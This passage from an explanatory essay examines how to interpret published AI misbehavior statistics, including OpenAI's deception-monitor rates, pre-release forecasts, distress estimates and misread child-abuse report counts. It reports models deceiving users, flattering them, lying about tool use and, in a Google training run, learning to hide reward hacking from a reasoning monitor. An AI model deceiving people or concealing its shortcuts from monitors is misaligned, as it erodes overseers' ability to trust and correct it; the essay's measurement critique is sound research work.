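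The 600 confirmed cases set a lower bound on prevalence. If the reviewers confirmed no case wrongly and counted none twice, at least 600 of the million transcripts, or 0.06%, contain misbehavior. The true figure may be much higher. In Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter data, a team that read the highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets would have found only about half of the hateful ones.

Changes in a lower bound are also hard to interpret. If the company hires more reviewers, confirmed cases will rise even if misbehavior doesn't. If a new model misbehaves in ways that the classifier scores low, confirmed cases may fall while misbehavior increases.

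A company can use its review queue to estimate prevalence if it also reviews a random sample of everything below the cut-off. The top 1,000 transcripts are all reviewed, so each confirmed case among them counts once. Each case in the random sample counts as one divided by its chance of selection. The random slots that a team sets aside to look for unfamiliar misbehavior can serve as this sample, but there are usually too few of them for a daily estimate. With 50 random slots a day for the other 999,000 transcripts, a single confirmed case would count as almost 20,000, and if there were none, the upper limit would still be 60,000 cases that day. Over 90 days, the slots would provide 4,500 labels, and if none were true cases, the upper limit would fall to an average of about 670 unreviewed cases a day.

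## What do AI developers' published misbehavior rates support?

AI developers can sample their own traffic, and some publish how often their models misbehave in it. An early example is OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model. OpenAI ran a monitor on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor checked for deception, meaning an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking.

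OpenAI also tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and estimated its precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

### What precision and recall leave open

These figures aren't enough to calculate how many responses were deceptive. Correcting a flag rate requires the false positive rate f, and precision gives f only if we know what share of the labeled set was deceptive. OpenAI doesn't state that share. If we call it π, and write P for precision and r for recall, then

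f = r × (1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π)

With OpenAI's figures, f is 0.197 × π/(1 − π). The table applies the Rogan–Gladen correction for several values of π, assuming the monitor's error rates were the same in real traffic as in the labeled set.

| Deceptive share of labeled set | Implied false positive rate | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
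| 8% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 19.7% | impossible | impossible |

The last row is impossible because the false positive rate can't exceed the flag rate. The error rates can be the same in GPT-5's traffic only if at most 9.6% of the labeled set was deceptive. Developers often build test sets with a much higher share of positive cases, so the monitor may well have had a different false positive rate in real traffic. If it did, we can't infer much from the published precision about how many of the flags in traffic were correct.

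We could instead assume that precision was 81% in the traffic too. The corrected rate is then the flag rate times P/r, which gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5. These are close to the raw figures because precision and recall are almost equal, so false flags and missed cases nearly cancel. But precision would be 81% for both models only if the monitor's false positive rate were about 1.0% on o3's responses and 0.4% on GPT-5's, and we have no particular reason to expect that.

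OpenAI could settle most of this by having people read a random sample of the flagged responses. With 400 flagged responses from each model, it could estimate the monitor's precision for each model with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Without such a check, the GPT-5 figure mainly supports an upper limit. If recall was 84%, at most 2.5% of responses (2.1%/0.84) were deceptive in the sense the monitor was meant to detect.

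OpenAI says the figures combine relatively minor deception with more concerning kinds. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, where it decided not to cite sources although its instructions required it to. In many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite, so some readers wouldn't call them deception.

The same system card also reports deception rates from tests designed to provoke deception, which are much higher than the rates in traffic. GPT-5 was deceptive in 17% of a set of coding tasks and in 9% of questions about images that OpenAI had removed, compared with 47% and 87% for o3. These rates are useful for comparing how the models behave in these tests, but they can't be used to estimate how often a ChatGPT user is deceived.

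### Comparing two models

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is more reliable than either rate. If the monitor has the same recall (r) and false positive rate (f) for both models, the difference between their flag rates is (r − f) times the difference between their true rates. Since r − f is positive for any monitor that is better than chance, the model with the higher flag rate also misbehaves more often. The size of the difference is fairly stable too, with o3's corrected rate 3.2 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GPT-5's in every possible row of the table above.

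Ratios are much less stable. The flag rate fell by 56% from o3 to GPT-5. After correction, the rate fell by 61% if 2% of the labeled set was deceptive and by 87% if 8% was. False positives add nearly the same amount to both flag rates, so the ratio between them is closer to 1 than the ratio between the true rates. Saying that GPT-5 "halved" deception would therefore probably understate the improvement, provided the monitor worked equally well on both models.

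If the monitor's recall changes between models, a comparison of their flag rates can get even the direction of the change in misbehavior wrong. Suppose deception rises from 2% to 3% of responses, but the new model's written reasoning reveals less, so the monitor's recall falls from 84% to 50%. With no false positives, the flag rate falls from 1.68% to 1.5%, and the developer reports an improvement.

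Recall would have to drop a lot to explain OpenAI's result. In the first row of the table, o3's true rate is 5.3%. If GPT-5 had deceived users just as often, recall would have had to fall from 84% to about 33% for the monitor to flag only 2.1% of its responses. There is evidence against such a large drop. In a section that OpenAI added to the system card in April 2026, tests in 24 environments found that monitors could infer behavior from GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning better, on average, than from o3's. GPT-5 also did better than o3 in all four of the deception tests that OpenAI ran on prepared tasks. GPT-5 therefore probably deceived users less often than o3, though we don't know by what factor.

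A change in the grader's false positive rate can also mislead, as happened in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the share of answers graded as hateful was 5.7% for GPT-5.4 and 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI looked into the failures and found that the new score was due to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations. A correction based on the grader's earlier error rates would not have revealed this.

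Comparisons are also easier to interpret when both models receive the same kind of input. OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily, in early A/B tests, which give different users different models during the same period. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's main chat model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. If the grader was equally accurate for both models, missed cases don't distort these percentages, because they lower both rates by the same factor, and any false positives would make the percentages understate the true reduction. But OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so readers can't tell whether sycophancy fell from 10% of responses to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

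### When training changes what the monitor can see

Training a model to avoid flags can make the developer's own monitor less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The model learned to discuss its shortcuts less without taking fewer of them.

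Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

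Suppose a monitor catches every hack that the model mentions and no others. Its recall is 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the number of hacks rises from 100 to 126, the monitor catches 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so its count falls by about 10% while hacking rises by 26%. Dividing both counts by the original recall of 0.888 leaves the 10% fall unchanged. A monitor that only counted hacking-related words would show a much larger fall.

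In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run, and the "signs of hacking" are an imperfect measure, so the percentages may not apply to other models. But the case shows why a developer should measure recall again after training that could affect the text its monitor reads. It can do this with tasks where the outcome reveals the cheating, whatever the model writes about it.

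### Forecasting rates before release

In 2026, OpenAI began estimating how often a new model would misbehave and publishing the estimates before most users had access to the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, delete the last response in each, and have the new model write a replacement. An LLM grader then checks each new response for specific kinds of misbehavior. After release, the same grader checks the new model's responses to real users, so the researchers can compare the forecast rates with the rates the grader finds.

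The analysis used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to false claims about using tools. The random sample makes these rates more meaningful than failure rates on difficult prompts. But it covers only part of OpenAI's traffic, excluding business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers' requests through the API, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

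The most prominent result is that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes (92%), while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts correctly predicted 7 of 13 (54%). A change counted as large if a category of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release.

Three of the usual tests' six failures were for extremism. None of the models produced extremist content on those prompts, so the tests predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the usual tests in 7 of 10. Failing to detect a change in extremism is a real weakness of the usual tests, but the comparison doesn't show that they would often predict a change in the wrong direction.

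The simulation also didn't clearly beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score under the planned measure was slightly worse, so Williams and colleagues report no support for their main hypothesis. The simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the simpler forecast in 8 of 11 categories, but a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much.

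The table gives six of the 20 categories, in flagged responses per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

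The first forecast would have been very useful, because it predicted that false claims about tools would triple. The last was off by a factor of 21 and predicted a change in the wrong direction. "Calculator hacking" means using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had performed a search. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't reproduce ChatGPT's real environment accurately enough. After separating the sources of error, the researchers estimated that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the reproduction had been perfect.

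OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across its forecasts and notes that the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. If the forecast is 20 per 100,000, the measured rate would typically be as low as 13 or as high as 30, and occasionally much further from the forecast. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

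### A forecast of what the grader will flag

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't establish the true rate of misbehavior, because graders built on the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, produced both the forecast and the result used to check it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their rates "refer to outputs of these fixed measurement procedures". They say OpenAI had validated the graders earlier but don't give the graders' recall or false positive rates.

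Suppose a grader catches every true case but also wrongly flags 50 of every 100,000 harmless responses. The simulated responses contain 5 true cases per 100,000, and the real ones contain 20. The forecast is then about 55 per 100,000, and the measured rate is about 70. The forecast appears to be off by a factor of only 1.3, although the true rate is four times as high in the real responses as in the simulated ones. Both published numbers are also several times too high as estimates of misbehavior.

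A small amount of human review could rule out much of this problem. For GPT-5.4, the researchers sampled about 700,000 conversations after release. If they graded one response from each, the measured harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 corresponds to about 440 flagged responses. A few people could read all of these in a few days and measure the grader's precision, but they would also have to sample unflagged responses to find out what it missed.

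The strong correlation between forecasts and measured rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) isn't evidence of accuracy in this sense either. Some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, so a method can achieve a high correlation by roughly predicting which categories are common and which are rare, even if it misses most changes from one model to the next.

Still, the study follows several good practices. The researchers registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They later improved the simulation and froze new forecasts before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made their method look better. They corrected and disclosed the mistake, and they call the final comparison with the usual tests non-confirmatory because the correction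 came after they had seen the results.

The study also found that, for the typical category, the measured rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI changed the instructions given to the models during this time, which may explain part of the variation. A comparison between one week of an old model and one week of a new one can therefore depend as much on which weeks are chosen as on how the models differ. The largest changes between models exceeded the largest changes within a deployment, so this concern matters most for small differences.

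### The rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

OpenAI published its first estimates from this method in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which is a violation rate of 46.6 per 100,000 outputs.

The method is far too imprecise to justify six digits. Even if the grader never made a mistake, OpenAI would need to grade almost two billion responses to bring the chance error down to half a unit in the last digit. The method's error is much larger. After release, the grader flagged 63.4 per 100,000 real responses, about a third more than the system card's estimate. OpenAI had expected the real rate to be lower than its estimate, because the estimate left out safeguards beyond the model's own training.

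OpenAI's intended use of these figures is still reasonable. It says that it mainly uses them to check for worrying increases, and that it would investigate if a serious category got much worse. An uncorrected flag rate can serve this purpose. If harassment flags rose from 50 to 500 per 100,000, staff would have good reason to investigate, whether the model or the grader had caused the increase. But if most flags are false, an unchanged rate is less reassuring, because a large increase in a rare behavior might barely change the total.

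OpenAI described its estimate for GPT-5.5 more carefully. It said that about 0.056% of responses "would be marked as potentially violating" the harassment policy, so the figure estimates how often responses would be flagged. It also said that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. The harassment estimate is about 20% higher than the one for GPT-5.4, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 harasses people more. The two estimates start from conversations with different models, and the difference is smaller than the method's median error.

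OpenAI was similarly cautious about fabricated facts, which it estimated to be more common for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. Before grading conversations, the company removes names and other identifying details. It suspects that this leads the grader to flag some honest answers as fabrications, possibly more often for one model than for the other. In that case, f differs between the models, and the apparent increase may not be real. Publishing this doubt with the result is good practice, but until OpenAI measures the effect, neither an increase nor a decrease in fabricated facts is well supported.

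The same report compares both models on OpenAI's internal coding tasks by having them continue the same earlier transcripts, so differences in employees' requests can't explain differences in the results. The monitor rated 0.01% of responses from each model at severity 3 and none at severity 4, the highest level. It had given a 3 to fewer than half of the severe cases in categories removed from its instructions, so the 0.01% mainly covers kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI already knew about.

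A count of zero at severity 4 also doesn't mean that the rate is zero. Williams and colleagues used roughly 120,000 internal transcripts to simulate GPT-5.5's use inside the company. If the published comparison used a sample of that size, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.0025%, or 25 cases per million transcripts, even if the monitor misses no cases.

Google has disclosed less about its coding agents. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the company analyzed a million coding tasks and said most flagged incidents came from agents that misunderstood instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively. This gives no rate of misbehavior, and the mix of causes among all incidents could be different if the monitor recognizes clumsy mistakes more easily than deliberate sabotage.

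### Can outsiders check the rates?

People outside these companies usually can't sample private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested a public substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to have published in exchange for free access to earlier OpenAI models. They had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared how often the grader flagged the rewritten responses with how often it flagged real ChatGPT traffic.

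For three of the models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that estimates made with WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates made with recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly showed which of two models had the lower rate 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to tell whether a kind of misbehavior occurs in roughly one response in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that one model is 20% safer than another.

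The method works much less well for agent behavior. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat consists largely of short chats without tools, so it rarely creates situations where such misbehavior happens. Outsiders are also hampered because companies seldom show them a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for answers that conceal uncertainty.

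Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each response contained anything misaligned, without defining the term. A common definition would have been hard to choose because companies disagree about which answers are acceptable. But GPT-5.4 Thinking is an OpenAI model, so without a definition its judgments may fit OpenAI's policies better than other companies' policies.

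The researchers acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, may favor OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, and it ranked the models in almost the same order. This rules out a quirk of one judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias. A judge from another company would be a better test, as would human labels for a random sample of each model's responses. An LLM judge's accuracy can differ enough between the two models it is judging to reverse their order, as it did for Gemma and Qwen in Fiedler's study.

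The ranking has some independent support. Eleven of the models were also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehavior, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misbehavior, or Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults such as making things up. They don't know which is right. If the second explanation is right, both rankings could be correct about everyday reliability but uninformative about sabotage or deliberate deception.

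### From signs of distress to a million people

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI also estimated how many of its users show signs of serious distress in a given week.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

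The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the number of such messages a suicidal user sends. Some users also appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

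Journalists quickly converted the percentages into numbers of people. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) multiplied 0.15% by more than 800 million weekly users. The multiplication is correct and gives about 1.2 million people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported that hundreds of thousands of users were at risk each week.

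But multiplying a small percentage from an imperfect classifier by 800 million doesn't make it more certain. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the true cases, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. It didn't publish the precision, recall or an interval for any of the estimates, or say whether 0.15% is the share of users flagged or a corrected figure.

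If the headline figure is the share flagged, the actual number of people could be considerably lower or higher. The following table corrects the figure using three hypothetical pairs of error rates, measured per user over a whole week.

| Recall | False positive rate | Corrected share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 1.2 million |
| 80% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.5 million |
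| 50% | 0.01% | 0.28% | 2.2 million |

When software checks every message, its false positive rate for users can easily reach 0.10%. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000 and a typical user sends 50 messages a week. If the mistakes are independent, about 0.05% of harmless users will be wrongly flagged at least once that week, which is a third of the published 0.15%. Users who send more messages are more likely to be wrongly flagged, so the estimate could rise with usage even if nobody's mental health has changed.

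The definition matters as much as the error rates. OpenAI estimated how many users have conversations with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, not how many users are at risk. A novelist writing a character's farewell letter might produce similar text, while a person in danger might never mention it to a chatbot. The headline's claim that a million users "discuss suicide" describes a broader group, since it would also include people who ask about prevention or about the death of a friend.

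OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day as the estimates, reports the chatbot's error rates on difficult prompts and says these rates aren't representative of average traffic. It doesn't give error rates for the software that identified users in distress.

OpenAI also published several figures for how much the chatbot's answers had improved, which differ because they measure different things. For conversations about severe mental health symptoms, it estimated that the new version of GPT-5 gave 65% fewer undesired responses in real traffic than the August version. On a set of difficult conversations, the share of undesired responses fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, according to an automated grader. Clinicians who compared the new version with the older GPT-4o found a 39% reduction. All three comparisons show a reduction, which is good evidence of some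 improvement, but none of the figures can substitute for the others.

The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of their judgments. Better software alone can't remove this uncertainty, because an estimate of undesired responses depends on whose judgment defines them. OpenAI disclosed the disagreement. It also warned that its estimates of users in distress might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior changed, and that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. If the company later reports that 0.10% of users show signs of suicidal planning, readers will need to know whether it used the same method both times before they can call that a decline.

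## How have counts of AI abuse and incidents been misread?

OpenAI at least knew how many users it had when it estimated how many were in distress. Organizations that collect reports from many companies, such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), usually don't know how much material those companies searched or how they decided what to report. American companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Most of the reports in one count had nothing to do with AI-generated abuse images, but for six months newspapers and politicians took that count as evidence of a flood of such images.

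### The 485,000 reports

In July 2025, the New York Times put the number of reports to NCMEC about AI-generated child sexual abuse material at 485,000 for January to June, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000, OpenAI 75,000, and Stability AI, which runs the image generator Stable Diffusion, fewer than 30. The story also appeared in Malaysia's The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025).

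The newspaper issued a correction the next day. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper explained that the total included both such material and attempts to create it. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) put the total for the same six months at 440,419, up from 6,835 a year earlier, and called the increase alarming. It didn't explain why its total was lower than 485,000.

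In January 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation that also ran in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The company had been scanning data it wanted to use to train AI models. It used *hashes*, short codes calculated from each file, to compare the data with a database of known abuse images of real children. Some kinds of hash also match similar images, such as cropped copies, so the user must set a threshold for how similar two images must be to count as a match. Amazon said it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives.

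In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied the reporting system, described Amazon's 380,000 reports as matches to known abuse images. Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025 therefore involved no AI-generated abuse material.

Almost none of these reports concerned abuse material, though the public had first taken them for AI-generated images and then for photographs of real victims. In April, Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that people had reviewed all 1,098,047 reports from its training data for 2025. They confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and found that the other 99.60% were false positives, which Amazon retracted. If the share was similar in the first half of the year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports from that period concerned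 real abuse material.

### Where the number went wrong

The reporting form had a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical documentation, a checked box means that a file is believed to contain AI-generated content, but Pfefferkorn lists other cases in which companies checked it: known abuse images in training data, text prompts asking for abuse images, and attempts to upload known images as part of a prompt. A better classifier would not have helped, because the companies were counting different things. NCMEC had known about the problem since at least February 2025, when Pfefferkorn's team interviewed its staff.

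Amazon's threshold made sense for cleaning training data. Wrongly deleting a harmless picture does almost no harm when there are billions of others, while missing an abuse image leaves it in the data. But Amazon also sent every match to NCMEC, where a false match uses up staff time and a missed one may leave a child in danger. A threshold chosen for deleting files was unlikely to suit reporting as well.

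Even so, the false positive rate was probably very low. Amazon says in its transparency report for 2025 that it scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the tool wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 1,800 harmless items. But it made about 250 false reports for each true one, because no more than about two in a million scanned items were confirmed abuse material.

Human review before reporting would have removed the false matches. Amazon reviewers already checked each match for its photo storage service, Amazon Photos. That service reported 21,437 images in 2025, almost five times as many as the training data scan turned out to have found. Even a check of 400 randomly chosen matches would almost certainly have shown Amazon's staff that more than 95% were false.

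Amazon filed such a large share of the reports that its decisions determined the national trend. Amazon AI Services, the account the company used for these reports, filed 30,759 in all of 2024, or 84 a day, according to Pfefferkorn. In the first half of 2025, it averaged over 2,000 a day. With Amazon included, NCMEC received about 7 times as many AI-related reports in those six months as in all of 2024. Without Amazon, the increase was much smaller, though still substantial for half a year. NCMEC received between 1.6 and 2.9 times as many reports, depending on how many of Amazon's 2024 reports carried the AI mark.

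Nobody outside the companies knew how many files they had scanned. A company that scans ten times as many files will find about ten times as many matches, even if abuse material is no more common than before. Amazon's figure of "billions" appeared only after the controversy and is too vague for calculating a rate. Most other companies have not published how many files they scanned.

### Who should have explained it?

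Pfefferkorn blamed Amazon for knowingly sending hundreds of thousands of useless or false reports, and NCMEC, which controlled the form, for publishing the total without explaining that the mark could mean several things. The press release for a Senate bill on AI training data repeated the mistake, citing the New York Times story as evidence that AI-generated abuse material was spreading at an alarming rate.

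NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year effort to modernize its reporting system, partly to allow more detailed reports. But it said companies decide almost entirely what to include, so a new system can't guarantee better information. Amazon's reports had contained neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false positives only a week earlier.

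In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not contain enough information to act on. It said it had set up a separate channel so that they wouldn't dilute its other reports. That channel later allowed NCMEC to subtract the reports from its total.

NCMEC's reply is convincing about the false positives, because only Amazon could have found them by looking at the files. It is less convincing about the published total. NCMEC knew in July 2025 that the checkbox was ambiguous and that most of the marked reports came from one account that sent no files, and it could have said so without Amazon's help.

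The companies' reporting has since improved. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon now has people confirm matches from public web data before reporting them, and its reports include the file and its web address. But the misreading has persisted, even in a MediaPost article about Bloomberg's findings, which repeated that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material.

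### What the 1.5 million reports contained

For 2025, NCMEC counted more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI. In March 2026, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* divided them into groups for the first time.

| Type of report | Number, at least |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no information to act on | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering or engaging with an abuse file using AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
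| AI's role unclear | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

Only about one report in 200 clearly concerned a user who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material, as the headlines had described. The true number could be much higher, because the groups add up to about 1.43 million and many reports lack detail. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts the number of reports in which the user's role was unclear at more than 200,000, which would account for most of the gap. If all of those concerned users who had made or possessed such material, the number would be about 207,000 instead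 of 7,000.

NCMEC's annual report also gives a figure of 182,000 reports of people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material. That equals the sum of the groups with 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000 reports. The group of 145,000, about four fifths of the total, consists of reports about users who submitted an abuse file to an AI tool without a text prompt. This may be a serious crime, but the description doesn't show that the user was trying to make a new image or that the tool produced one.

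The new figures also show that some of the criticism in January went too far. Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that reports of it were "very low-volume". That conclusion relied partly on a comment by Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in very small volumes. By NCMEC's breakdown, those companies made about 400,000 such reports, though McNulty may have been talking only about training data, the subject of Bloomberg's story. The other 380,000 reports were not evidence of an increase, but there could still have been one.

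### The same mark also missed cases

Flags can undercount as well. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that NCMEC staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies marked just over 11,000 files that way over the same period, although the reporting form had offered the option since October 2023. Even if all those marks were correct, they covered only about 7% of the files the staff identified. Amazon's reports probably aren't counted in either figure, because they contained no files.

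The count of marked reports thus greatly overstated how much AI-generated abuse material companies were reporting, while the count of marked files understated it by a factor of at least 14, so no single correction factor could fix both. The staff's own count doesn't measure prevalence either, because it covers only files that companies chose to send, and staff may fail to recognize the most realistic fakes.

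The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts assess abuse imagery, recorded 449,298 images as showing child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 4,586, or 1%, were AI-generated, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. This is the share among images the IWF acted on, which may differ from the share on the internet as a whole. The IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 for the same year, but it counts videos as well as images and includes only realistic material.

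The IWF's figures are better evidence of growth than the checkbox, since people assessed the images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The New York Times story also cited the IWF's count of 1,286 AI-generated videos in the first half of 2025, up from two a year earlier. Analysts may have searched more or become better at finding such material, but that alone would hardly explain a rise from two to 1,286. AI-generated abuse material has very probably become more common, even though the most quoted evidence for the increase was wrong.

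The count of marked reports made headlines again in November 2026, including IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). Childlight, a child safety institute at the University of Edinburgh, calculated that rise by comparing 4,700 reports in 2023 with more than 400,000 in 2025. The new total appears to leave out Amazon's 1.1 million reports, which removes the largest error. But companies could mark files as AI-generated for only the last three months of 2023, so the 2023 figure is probably too low. According to EconoTimes, Childlight itself warned that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

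Childlight uses surveys to estimate how many children experience abuse online. *Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) combined surveys of representative samples and found that 6.7% of children reported online solicitation in the past year. Survey results don't rise because a company scans more files, but they depend heavily on definitions. Solicitation here includes unwanted sexual messages from other children, and some surveys also counted messages sent to many people at once. The surveys don't measure how many AI-generated images exist.

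### Incident databases

Several organizations collect reports of all kinds of harm from AI. A nonprofit maintains the AI Incident Database using submissions, mostly links to news articles. Editors decide whether an article describes harm or near harm involving an AI system, and group articles about the same event under one incident number. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor. Its software searches news from around the world, classifies articles that seem to describe AI incidents or hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm), and groups those about the same event.

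An event therefore enters either collection only if somebody notices it, a journalist or another writer writes about it, and an editor or a program accepts it. The share of events that pass all three steps is like a classifier's recall, except that nobody has measured it. Suppose 5,000 AI incidents happen in a year and 3% of them get into a database, adding 150 entries. If journalists become more interested in AI and the share rises to 4.5% the next year, the database will add 225 entries, an increase of 50%, even if the number of incidents stays the same.

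Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. More harm, more press coverage or more submissions could explain the increase. People also used AI more. If use tripled, the rate of incidents per use would have fallen by almost half. Editors also add older events when they learn of them, so a recent year can look better than it was.

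NCMEC's figures on child sex trafficking show how much a change in reporting rules can affect a count. Online platforms sent it 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than twelve times as many. NCMEC attributes the rise to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that made these reports mandatory, and says the new number reflects the extent of trafficking more realistically. The earlier numbers were too low, so the rise is very weak evidence that trafficking became more common.

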